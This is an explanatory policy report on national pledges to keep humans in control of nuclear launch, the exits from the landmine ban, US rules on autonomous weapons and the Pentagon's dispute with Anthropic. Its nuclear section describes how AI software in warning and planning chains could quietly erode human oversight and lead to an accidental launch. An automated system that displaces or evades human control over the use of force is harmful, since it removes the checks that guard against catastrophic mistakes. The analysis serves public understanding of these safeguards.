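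The five governments that withdrew announced their plans, held public votes and remained bound during the six-month notice period. The Soviet Union, by contrast, stayed in the biological weapons treaty while secretly breaking it. A lawful exit ends a pledge just as surely as a secret breach, but it gives other countries time to respond and lets them keep trusting the remaining members' declarations.

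### American policy without a treaty

The United States never joined the Ottawa Convention, mainly because it wanted to keep mines for the defence of South Korea. Presidents have therefore been able to set and reverse most landmine policy on their own. In June 2014 Barack Obama's administration promised not to produce or acquire more antipersonnel mines, and that September it gave up their use outside the Korean Peninsula. On January 31, 2020, the first Trump administration cancelled those limits and let senior commanders use self-deactivating mines anywhere in the world in exceptional circumstances. Joe Biden's administration restored the Obama limits on June 21, 2022.

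American practice changed much less than these announcements suggest. According to Abramson, the United States had produced no new mines, had used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and had transferred none until 2024. Trump's 2020 policy made it easier for commanders to use mines, but none did.

Biden's administration then broke its own policy. The 2022 policy barred the United States from exporting antipersonnel mines or helping anyone outside Korea do what the treaty prohibits. On November 20, 2024, about two weeks after the Democrats lost the presidential election, the administration announced that it would send such mines to Ukraine, and on December 2 it announced a second shipment. Officials called this a limited exception, but ICBL-CMC considers it an apparent reversal of an export moratorium dating from 1992. Ukraine, as a treaty member, had also promised never to acquire these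 weapons. Russian infantry were advancing in eastern Ukraine, so the immediate pressure came from the battlefield, but Biden, with two months left in office, also had little to fear from voters.

On December 2, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo rescinding the 2022 policy and ordering a new one. The memo removed the geographical limits and let commanders decide where to use self-deactivating mines. Congress did not vote on any of these reversals. The five European governments needed legislation and a six-month wait. Even with a consensus at home, their obligations ended between nine and eleven months after the ministers' joint statement.

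They also had to replace weapons they had destroyed. Finland and Poland had each got rid of about a million mines under the treaty, whereas the United States still had roughly three million and could ship some to Ukraine at once. Destroying the mines was a sunk cost in Fearon's sense, and it made the change of policy slower and more expensive.

### What the bans still achieve

The landmine ban remains one of the most widely accepted arms treaties. It has 162 members now that five countries have withdrawn and Lebanon has joined (Rising, 2026, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*). Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the British demining charity MAG, reports that a total of 163 square kilometres of land was cleared and 115,000 mines were destroyed in 2025. Members of the cluster munition treaty had destroyed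 all their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million munitions, by the end of 2023.

Casualties have risen recently despite these achievements. Mines and unexploded weapons killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, up from 6,279 the year before and the most in five years. Many of these casualties were in countries that have not joined the treaty, including Myanmar and Syria, which had the most. Russia and Myanmar's army, the heaviest users of mines, have never pledged to stop using them.

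Production is a more direct threat to the ban. In 2025, ICBL-CMC listed 12 countries that produced antipersonnel mines or reserved the right to, all of them outside the treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they will start making them too, and Polish officials have discussed acquiring as many as a million. Human Rights Watch warned in *Landmines* (2026) that new production and use were undermining the treaty. In 2026, an Estonian parliamentary committee introduced a bill to repeal the country's legal ban on transferring antipersonnel mines, according to Riigikogu's *The National Defence Committee initiated a Bill for allowing transfer of landmines*.

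In the campaign's 2026 report, Rising does not list any of the five countries as a new user of mines. Finland would not have to wait for new production before laying its first mines, because in 2025 it still had more than 12,000 that the treaty had let it keep for training and research.

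## Human control of nuclear launch, 2022 to 2026

No government has publicly asked for a machine that can start a nuclear war by itself, whereas the five European governments that left the landmine ban wanted a weapon their armies could use. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control of nuclear weapons, each in its own words, and the American pledge has already outlasted a change of party in the White House. The scope of these pledges depends on whether their wording covers only the decision to launch or also the warnings, briefings and orders around it.

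### What each government promised

In January 2021 an American commission on AI and national security recommended that nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". In June 2022 Britain pledged in a defence strategy on AI that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", according to the Arms Control Association's collection of national statements.

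In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint working paper to a conference on the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Working papers are statements that delegations circulate, and they are not binding, so any of the three governments could disown this one at any time. Two months later, Biden's Nuclear Posture Review used the same wording for the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, which include orders to stop.

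In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed human control only over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the statement in their accounts of the meeting. A month later, Biden signed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025. Section 1638 protects the "positive human actions" that carry out a president's nuclear decisions but does not mention how the president reaches those decisions.

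In May 2026 the Trump administration promised, in a report for that year's NPT conference, to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Biden's review had promised one for "all actions critical to" informing and executing those decisions. The newer version drops the reference to each critical action, although "in all cases" makes it sound stricter. A government could therefore argue that one officer somewhere in the warning chain satisfies it. No official is known to have made that argument, and the drafters may have just wanted a shorter sentence.

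Russia was more guarded. In December 2024 it told the United Nations that human control over weapons that use AI was "an important constraint", but it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. In its report for the 2026 NPT conference, Russia said it ensures that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in nuclear matters, under strict oversight by the country's highest political and military leaders.

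China's arms control white paper of November 2025 calls it essential that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" stay under human control. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Pakistan described human control over decisions on nuclear use as "a principle Pakistan supports" and urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse it, which is slightly less than promising to follow it. (Pakistan and the three Western powers also endorsed a 2024 summit text from Seoul that repeats the formula of 2022.)

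| Statement | Form | What humans control |
|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | Conference working paper | All actions critical to informing and executing the decision |
| US, October 2022 | Policy review | The same, including decisions to stop |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Summit readouts | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | Statute without penalties | Carrying out the president's decision |
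| China, November 2025 | White paper | "All relevant weapons systems" |
| India, February 2026 | Speech | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| Russia, 2026 | Conference report | A "decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons |
| US, May 2026 | Conference report | Informing and executing the decision |

A president or cabinet could drop every item in the table except section 1638 without asking a legislature. Even with section 1638 in place, a president could automate much of the process leading up to a launch, because the section covers only the last stage.

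### Where software could shape a launch

The timeline below shows the difference between "the decision to use" and "informing and executing". Its times are rough and assume an attack with missiles from Russian silos, which would take about half an hour to reach the United States. Missiles from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in less than half that time.

| Minute | What happens | What software could do |
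|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Missiles launch and satellites register their heat | Judge whether the heat comes from missiles, fires or sunlight |
| 2–5 | Officers assess the warning and call a conference | Combine data from many sensors and attach a confidence score |
| 6–10 | Radars pick up the missiles | Count the warheads and predict their targets |
| 10–16 | The president hears a briefing and chooses a response | Rank the options and forecast the enemy's reply |
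| 16–20 | Officers send the order and crews launch | Assign targets to missiles and format the order |
| 30 | The first warheads land | |

Suppose the first program misclassifies sunlight on clouds as missile exhaust and reports an attack with 98 percent confidence. A second program predicts that the warheads will hit the American missile fields. A third recommends launching the missiles in those fields before they are destroyed. The president has six minutes to decide, and nobody on the call has looked at the raw satellite data. The president follows the recommendation and starts a nuclear war by mistake.

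The launch would be consistent with the Lima sentence, and also with section 1638 because human crews turned the keys. It would arguably break the 2022 promise to keep human control over actions critical to informing the decision. But none of the three governments has published a list of the actions it considers critical, so an official could reply that the satellite program was only one of several inputs.

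Officers' checks on warnings matter because attacks are so rare. Suppose that during a severe crisis the chance of a real attack in any given hour is 1 in 1,000, and that the satellite program detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 hours without one. Over a million such hours, the program would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and raise 999 false alarms, so only about half of its alarms would be real.

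The United States looks for confirmation from a second kind of sensor. Suppose radar also catches 99 percent of real attacks and confirms 1 in 100 false satellite alarms. It would confirm about 980 of the 990 real alarms and only about 10 of the 999 false ones, so an alarm that both sensors support would be real 99 percent of the time. But this works only if the two sensors' errors are independent. If one program interprets both streams of data and carries its satellite error over to the radar, the chance of a real attack stays near 50 percent, even though the president would be told that two sensors agreed.

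On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles, he did not trust the new satellites, and ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alert. Petrov had no launch authority, so a government could replace an officer in his position with software and still truthfully say that humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

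Better software could also prevent a mistake like the one Petrov caught. If the program in the example raised a false alarm in only 1 of every 10,000 quiet hours, an alarm would be real about 91 percent of the time even without radar. A rule that kept AI out of every step before the president's decision could therefore make an accidental war more likely. There is a stronger case for keeping a person at these steps who can examine the evidence independently of the program and has time to reject its result.

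### Decision support in nuclear command

US nuclear commanders want to use AI for work that supports launch decisions. Daryl Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that in October 2024 the head of US nuclear forces said advanced AI would "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". In March 2026 his successor said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it analyse "vast data streams". He did not say whether those streams included missile warnings.

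Kimball argues that AI is attractive because it is fast, but that this speed threatens human oversight of both the decisions and the plans behind them. A president in a crisis chooses from options that planners prepared months or years earlier. If software picks the targets and estimates the casualties for those options, it influences the launch decision long before any warning arrives, when no one is under time pressure and few outsiders are paying attention.

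The human role could therefore shrink without any government changing its stated policy. Each new program would probably look like a modest improvement, such as a better filter for satellite images or a quicker way to match weapons to targets. Officers who saw the software perform well in hundreds of exercises would have good reason to trust it and would get less practice judging the data without it. A general who wrongly overruled the program would also have more to explain than one who followed it.

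However, the public evidence for this kind of erosion is indirect. The commanders' statements show that they use AI for analysis, but not that officers have lost the ability to question a warning. Kimball's organisation campaigns for arms control, so it has reason to stress the danger. Nuclear powers closely guard the details that would settle the matter, such as how many people must review an alert and what they can see.

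### The Trump-Xi summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In Beijing they agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at a Chinese university. American and Chinese officials had held such talks in Geneva in May 2024, but the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the AI talks planned for September as the first under Trump.

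On September 15, before Xi's visit to Washington, two Democrats, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey, wrote to Trump asking him to obtain Xi's commitment that humans would control any decision to launch nuclear weapons (IANS, *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes*, 2026). Xi had affirmed almost exactly that with Biden in Lima less than two years earlier. Apparently the lawmakers either did not regard the Lima sentence as a firm Chinese commitment or wanted Xi to repeat it to a Republican president. They also wrote that the United States "already requires" AI to respect the human role, citing section 1638, which Lieu's office said they had written. "Requires" overstates the provision, which declares what AI "should not" do.

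At the White House on September 24, President Xi said China and the United States should ensure that "the development of AI is always under human control". But President Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interprets as continued opposition to guardrails. On September 26, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel could help if, for example, one country's software attacked the other's networks by mistake, but it doesn't commit either country to keeping a human anywhere in its nuclear launch procedure.

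After the Shenzhen meeting on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". "SI", short for super intelligence, is the administration's preferred name for AI. Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", AsiaOne reports.

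Bessent's description is broader than the Lima sentence because it extends beyond nuclear weapons. But "involved" is weaker than "control", since an officer who watches a screen while software runs an attack is involved in it without controlling it. In the first half of his description, Bessent even assumes that the software makes the decisions. The limit to "major" actions would leave out a single drone strike, and perhaps many successive strikes if nobody counts them as one operation.

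The Chinese government published a different account. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is close to what he said in Washington in September. The article mentions neither military decisions nor an agreement about them. Trump, Xi and Putin issued their Shenzhen declaration on nuclear war as a separate document.

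Bessent may have added a military meaning when he paraphrased Xi's general remark. Or the leaders may have discussed military operations in private, and Beijing may have preferred not to publish a limit on its armed forces. There is too little evidence to tell which. Either way, China could later deny the agreement without contradicting a published statement, whereas in 2024 both governments endorsed the same wording.

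No joint text on military AI appears to have followed, and neither side had explained the understanding when Udinmwen wrote about it on November 28. Bessent runs the Treasury, which has no part in nuclear command, so a clarification would have to come from the White House or the Pentagon. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How the nuclear powers voted at the United Nations

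In October 2025 Mexico proposed the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. It demands that humans keep "control and oversight" over the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", including any that use AI, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). This goes further than the Lima sentence because it covers sensors and networks as well as the decision to use nuclear weapons.

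The United States and Russia both voted no when the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links the American vote to a broader objection. The United States had just opposed another resolution, on military AI in general, saying that it risked "creating a global governance regime" for the technology. Biden's administration had supported a similar text a year earlier. The full Assembly passed the nuclear resolution on December 1, according to ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian think tank. (The James Martin Center gives a tally of 118 to 9, with the same 44 abstentions, which is probably the vote in the full Assembly.)

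Russia explained its position at more length in the debate, according to the United Nations transcript *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate called the resolution premature because countries do not share a definition of AI or of human control. Without agreed terms, he argued, any commitment would be speculative and open to many interpretations. He wanted nuclear-armed states to discuss the subject mainly among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability.

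Russia's complaint about definitions is accurate, but it applies equally to the promise in Russia's own NPT report a few months later, since nobody has defined a "decisive role" either. Mexico had also kept the resolution modest, with no new process and no cost to the UN. Australia's delegate noted that the resolution's preamble supported the existing commitments of China, France, Britain and the United States.

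Washington voted against a text that endorsed its own policy, then repeated that policy six months later. The two decisions are consistent if the administration accepts human control as an American rule but refuses to let other countries demand it. This gives rivals a reason to doubt the pledge, because a government that rejects outside scrutiny can quietly reinterpret its promise more easily than one that has agreed to report on its compliance.

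### Why the promise outlasted Biden

In June 2026, a month after repeating the promise of human control over nuclear launch, the Trump administration ordered a broad revision of Biden's policies on military AI. It was not keeping those policies out of habit, so the nuclear promise must have had some advantage that the others lacked.

The US pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launch has lasted mainly because the United States gives up very little by keeping it. A country might want automatic retaliation if it feared losing all its weapons or leaders in a surprise attack. The United States has less reason to fear this because submarines that are hard to find carry roughly half of its deployed warheads, and several officials are in line to succeed a president who is killed. A machine that could launch without a human would add little to this deterrent and would create a new way to start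 a war by accident.

The armed forces support the promise too. Jack Shanahan, the general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said in 2019 that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause before adding AI. Nuclear officers spend their careers in a system built to prevent any launch the president hasn't ordered. The promise also leaves commanders free to use AI for most of what they want, as their remarks about data analysis suggest. They would probably support it less if it required them to remove software from warning or planning.

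The idea had slight bipartisan support in Congress from the start. In 2023 three Democrats (Markey, Lieu and Don Beyer) and one Republican, Ken Buck, sought a legal ban on nuclear launches by AI. Better evidence of Republican support came in June 2026, when the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted such a ban in its draft of the 2027 NDAA. Liang reports that the clause forbids using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

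It is unclear how much this clause prohibits. On a narrow reading it bans only a machine that gives the order, but a broader reading could also stop a president from relying on an AI assessment, because that would arguably be using AI for the decision. Eight days before the committee finished its draft, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a ban on AI in nuclear targeting. The committee did not adopt it, which suggests that the senators intended the narrow reading.

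The Senate bill was still a committee draft in mid-October 2026, as Cooper and Burke note, and the clause does not appear to have become law by early December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and supporters will have to put the clause in a new one. The promise would remain presidential policy, as it was before anyone drafted the clause.

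### Perimeter and the fear of a disabling strike

Leaders give up little by making this promise as long as they are confident they could still retaliate after an attack. In the early 1980s Soviet leaders were losing that confidence. The United States was preparing to base Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners believed these missiles could reach Moscow in under ten minutes, although American officials said the missiles lacked the range. A strike that killed the Soviet leadership might leave thousands of Soviet missiles intact with nobody to order their launch.

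The Soviet answer was Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand by Western writers, which went on duty in 1985. Former Soviet officers, including Valery Yarynich, have described how it worked. The leadership could switch it on in a crisis. Sensors then looked for the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the system checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it detected explosions and could not reach the General Staff, authority to launch passed to a small crew of officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles.

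The designers had also considered a version without the officers, which would have retaliated by itself. The American journalist David Hoffman writes in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that the Soviet leadership decided against it. Even frightened leaders building a doomsday system kept people at the final step, which supports the view that few governments want to give up that decision.

But the people in the bunker would have had little basis for a decision, only the system's reports that bombs had exploded and that Moscow was silent. A crew with orders to fire in those conditions is a human in the loop and would satisfy a promise of human control over the decision, but it would not satisfy Britain's promise of "human political control" unless switching the system on beforehand counts. Russia's 2026 statement about oversight by the highest leaders raises the same question, because the head of its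 missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

Yarynich defended Perimeter as a restraint. He argued that a leader who knew retaliation was certain could wait to see whether a warning was real instead of launching within minutes. He may well be right about the leader's incentives, but the country would then depend on sensors and software to tell an attack from an accident in a crisis. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which makes his explanation more plausible, since a government that mainly wanted to deter an American first strike would have announced the system.

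The same fear has produced similar proposals in the United States. In 2019 the specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster Russian and Chinese missiles were leaving the president too little time, and that the country should consider its own automated response system. The idea found little support. China may have more reason for concern, because American conventional weapons and missile defences threaten its smaller force. If a government came to believe that an enemy could destroy its leadership and most of its weapons in one attack, the gain from automation (*G* in the earlier inequality) would no longer be tiny.

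### A promise that nobody has tested

No crisis has yet tested these promises. The four-day war between India and Pakistan in May 2025 came nine months before Misri's statement in Geneva. Russia has threatened nuclear use over Ukraine, but there is no public sign that it or any other state came close to launching. The leaders who made the promises have never had to decide whether to wait for a human check at the risk of losing their missiles. The American promise formally remains in place, but so far it has been easy to keep.

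A breach would also be hard to identify. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the nuclear powers had not agreed on definitions, limits or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major ones were not discussing how to put the principle into practice. The Pentagon's definition of a human in the loop fits a drone pilot much better than an analyst who reads a warning screen. Two governments using different definitions could therefore accuse each other of automating nuclear command and both be right by their own definitions.

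Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear launch would be harder to verify by inspection than limits on almost any other weapon. Inspectors can count missiles in silos without learning how to stop a launch. To confirm that a person must approve a launch, they would need to see the codes, networks and procedures that an enemy could attack to prevent retaliation, and a government could install different software after they left. For the foreseeable future, other countries will have to rely on spies, defectors and retired officers to learn whether these promises are kept. The Soviet Perimeter system went on duty in 1985, but most Western readers first heard of it in 1993, two years after the Soviet Union dissolved, when the American researcher Bruce Blair described it in the *New York Times*.

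## American rules on human judgment in autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the United States has never promised to keep a human in the loop for conventional weapons. The phrase has been policy since 2012, under Barack Obama, Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Trump again. Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, but no new version appears to have come out by early December. His administration has instead changed the contracts, offices and budgets that give the phrase practical effect, and some senators have responded by trying to write the phrase into law.

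### What the directive requires

The main rule comes from the Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment.

A weapon must attack only within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for instructions. Operators must have a display they can understand and a clear way to switch functions on and off. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and repeat some tests if its software changes. The department wants to reduce unintended attacks to an "acceptable" level but does not define that level.

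The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that called "appropriate" "a flexible term" because the right level of judgment can vary with the weapon, the kind of war and even the function within a weapon. Judgment differs from manual control. A commander might study a valley, conclude that only enemy vehicles are there, and send in a drone that picks its own targets for an hour. The commander has judged where, when and why to use force, which can satisfy the directive even though nobody approves the individual strikes.

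### Which weapons need senior approval

New autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

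Whether a weapon needs this review depends largely on how precisely an operator chooses the target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific target group", but a model of tank does not. The same attack drone could therefore need review or not, depending on how its operator chooses targets.

| What the weapon does | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks six tanks that an operator has picked out | Semi-autonomous | No |
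| Attacks any tank of a certain model that it finds in an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Does the same while an operator watches and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Shoots down missiles approaching a crewed ship while an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Jams enemy equipment by itself without physical force | Autonomous | No |

A drone that can work in both of the first two ways needs the review. Weapons that don't need it still go through ordinary testing and legal checks. Mines, unarmed vehicles and cyber weapons fall outside the directive. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, said other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

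The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", and the directive puts no time limit on the waiver. The duty to design for human judgment still applies. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to tell Congress about any waiver.

### Why it is not a ban

A weapon that passes the review may select and kill people without human supervision. The Congressional Research Service stresses that American policy does not prohibit such weapons, contrary to some news reports. Officials have not said publicly whether the United States has any.

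The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) has changed little since it came out. A 2017 amendment only updated titles and references. The 2023 revision grew from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise the reviewers. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision imposed no major new limits but turned a vague process into a procedure officials could follow. A clear procedure can make careless approvals less likely, but it also gives developers a surer route to approval.

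Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding by congressional researchers that no weapon was known to have gone through it, and a Pentagon official declined to say in January 2023 whether any had. The review may have discouraged developers, the exemptions may have covered everything they built, or the department may have approved weapons in secret. Congress has since required yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These inform the defence committees, but the public and foreign governments will learn nothing from them unless someone releases them.

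### Anthropic's two limits

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The strategy ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). No American law requires a person to approve each attack. A supplier that accepts the clause therefore cannot object if the military uses its model in a fully autonomous weapon, provided the weapon is otherwise legal.

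Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had stricter terms for military customers, barring "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a top secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million with those terms in place. The limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do or shut down a model once the military had deployed it.

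In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not reliably run lethal weapons by itself and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. But he left open the future use of autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes him as saying that they "may prove critical for our national defense". The department was not publicly known to be using Claude in such a weapon, so the two sides were arguing about a future option.

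Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might compel it to supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the label implied that Claude endangered national security, while compelling its supply implied that it was essential.

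After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency on February 27 to stop using its products and called it a "woke" company that wanted to dictate how the military fights. Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic and promised "a better and more patriotic service". A formal supply-chain designation followed in early March. Both men presented a supplier's limit on autonomous weapons as disloyalty to the troops. A similar nationalist argument could be used against a government's own pledge, though neither man attacked the directive's call for human judgment.

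The government also had a serious argument that an elected president, rather than a software company, should decide how the armed forces use AI. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. An officer facing incoming missiles would not have time for that call. Michael also wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, and complained that one of its executives had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation.

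Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, said the company had no objection to that operation, and offered to help the military move to another supplier. Refusing to sell a product for one purpose is not a veto if the customer can buy elsewhere, but it can come close to one if the product is much better than the alternatives. Hegseth himself had said Claude had "exquisite capabilities".

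### Two courts disagree

Hegseth's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk rested on two laws, and the company challenged it in two courts. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered the case. A judge's order in California still blocked the wider government ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

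On August 27 the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law that Congress wrote to guard against sabotage by adversaries. Government lawyers had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, and relied on the argument that the government could not trust Anthropic. The court doubted that officials really feared sabotage. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had written to Amodei about a draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

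The Washington court reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned a 2018 law on the security of government technology purchases. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* adds that the majority considered it the secretary's responsibility to balance risks from new technology. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

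Both cases could continue. After the California ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to do so. The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December.

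Even if Anthropic won completely, a company could not hold the government to a limit on autonomous weapons. The California court protected Anthropic only from punishment for refusing the Pentagon's terms. It accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, so the military can still buy a model from a company that accepts those terms. Refusing has also become more expensive, as other suppliers with similar doubts will have noticed. Anthropic told the Washington court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

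### The June order and the new command

The deadline that Trump's June memorandum set for updating the directive passed in early September. In the same memorandum, Trump ordered the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Congress might learn of a new directive before the public does, because the defense secretary must notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons.

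The delay may have ordinary causes. Tan wrote in July that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and a new definition would determine which projects need senior approval. The Pentagon also has little reason to hurry, because the current text already permits autonomous weapons and allows a waiver in an emergency.

Hegseth has moved faster on organisation. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that he had ordered the creation of a "direct reporting" manager for unmanned weapons. On September 30 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services. Two weeks later, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker,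 2026) reported that each service would also set up its own component of the new command.

An internal memo of November 30 gave the team building the command until December 4 to send guidance to the forces and tell the services to create career fields for robotics. The team was to discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress by December 31 and have a nominee for commander ready by January 7, 2027. The command should begin operating by October 1, 2027. Vincent notes that a new combatant command needs authorisation by law, but the memo's fallback is for the secretary to "delegate available authorities as necessary". The Pentagon evidently intends to build as much of the command as it can even if Congress does nothing.

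The administration wants to cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds while the new command brings in unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. Under the directive, the office sets standards for realistic tests, judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them, and approves test plans for the largest programmes. If Congress agrees to the cut, the remaining staff will probably have to test fewer weapons or test them less thoroughly. A commander can judge where to send an autonomous drone only if someone has found out how it behaves when an enemy jams or deceives it. The cut could therefore weaken human judgment even if the directive does not change.

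### The administration's case for speed

The administration argues that slow adoption is dangerous. Hegseth's team calls its work Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen helped defeat a larger French army. Hegseth compared the longbow to cheap, mass-produced drones that can defeat expensive weapons. Autonomous drones could keep fighting after an enemy jams their radio links, and American officials have said they may have to develop such weapons if rivals do. If China fielded them in large numbers first, soldiers could die because of American restraint.

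Its supporters can also point out that the existing rules remain in force. A contract for "any lawful use" does not permit an unlawful attack, and every new weapon still needs a legal review. If each supplier wrote its own limits, soldiers would have to remember different rules for different software. Earlier administrations argued that automated targeting could hit military objectives more accurately and harm fewer civilians. That is plausible for some weapons, if tests show the software works.

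These are good reasons to want autonomous weapons, but they are weaker evidence that the present safeguards are adequate, because people have to carry those safeguards out. A government that wants to review more weapons in less time would normally hire more testers. The administration's best reply is that it has kept the text Biden's Pentagon wrote, including the review by three officials, and has not publicly announced any exceptions.

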